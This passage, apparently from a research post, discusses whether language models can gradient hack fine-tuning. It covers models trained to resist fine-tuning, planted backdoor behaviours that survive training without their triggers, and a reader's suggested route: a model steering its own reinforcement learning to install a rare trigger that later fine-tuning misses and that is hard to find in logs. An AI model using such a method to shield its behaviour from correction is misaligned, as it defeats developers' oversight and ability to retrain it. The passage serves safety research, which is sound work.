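Developers, however, can directly train a model to resist fine-tuning, using thousands of simulated attacks. A model in ordinary training gets no such practice. It would have to work out from general knowledge how its own weights produce its behaviour, which no current interpretability tool can do reliably for a large network. This is the best reason to accept the conclusion for present models, but it would weaken if models became much better at understanding their own weights.

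The argument applies only to behaviour that the fine-tuning data activate. Training directly against a behaviour overcomes most defences in a few hundred steps, while planted behaviours have partly survived 3,000 steps of training on data that never included their triggers. The toy network shows the same contrast, with five steps when the behaviour is trained against directly and 570 when it is not.

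A reader of *Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?* described a way to combine the two cases. During reinforcement learning, a model could in principle choose actions that train it to respond to a rare trigger. Later supervised fine-tuning without that trigger might leave the response in place. The trigger would have to appear somewhere in the reinforcement learning logs, but finding it could be impractical.
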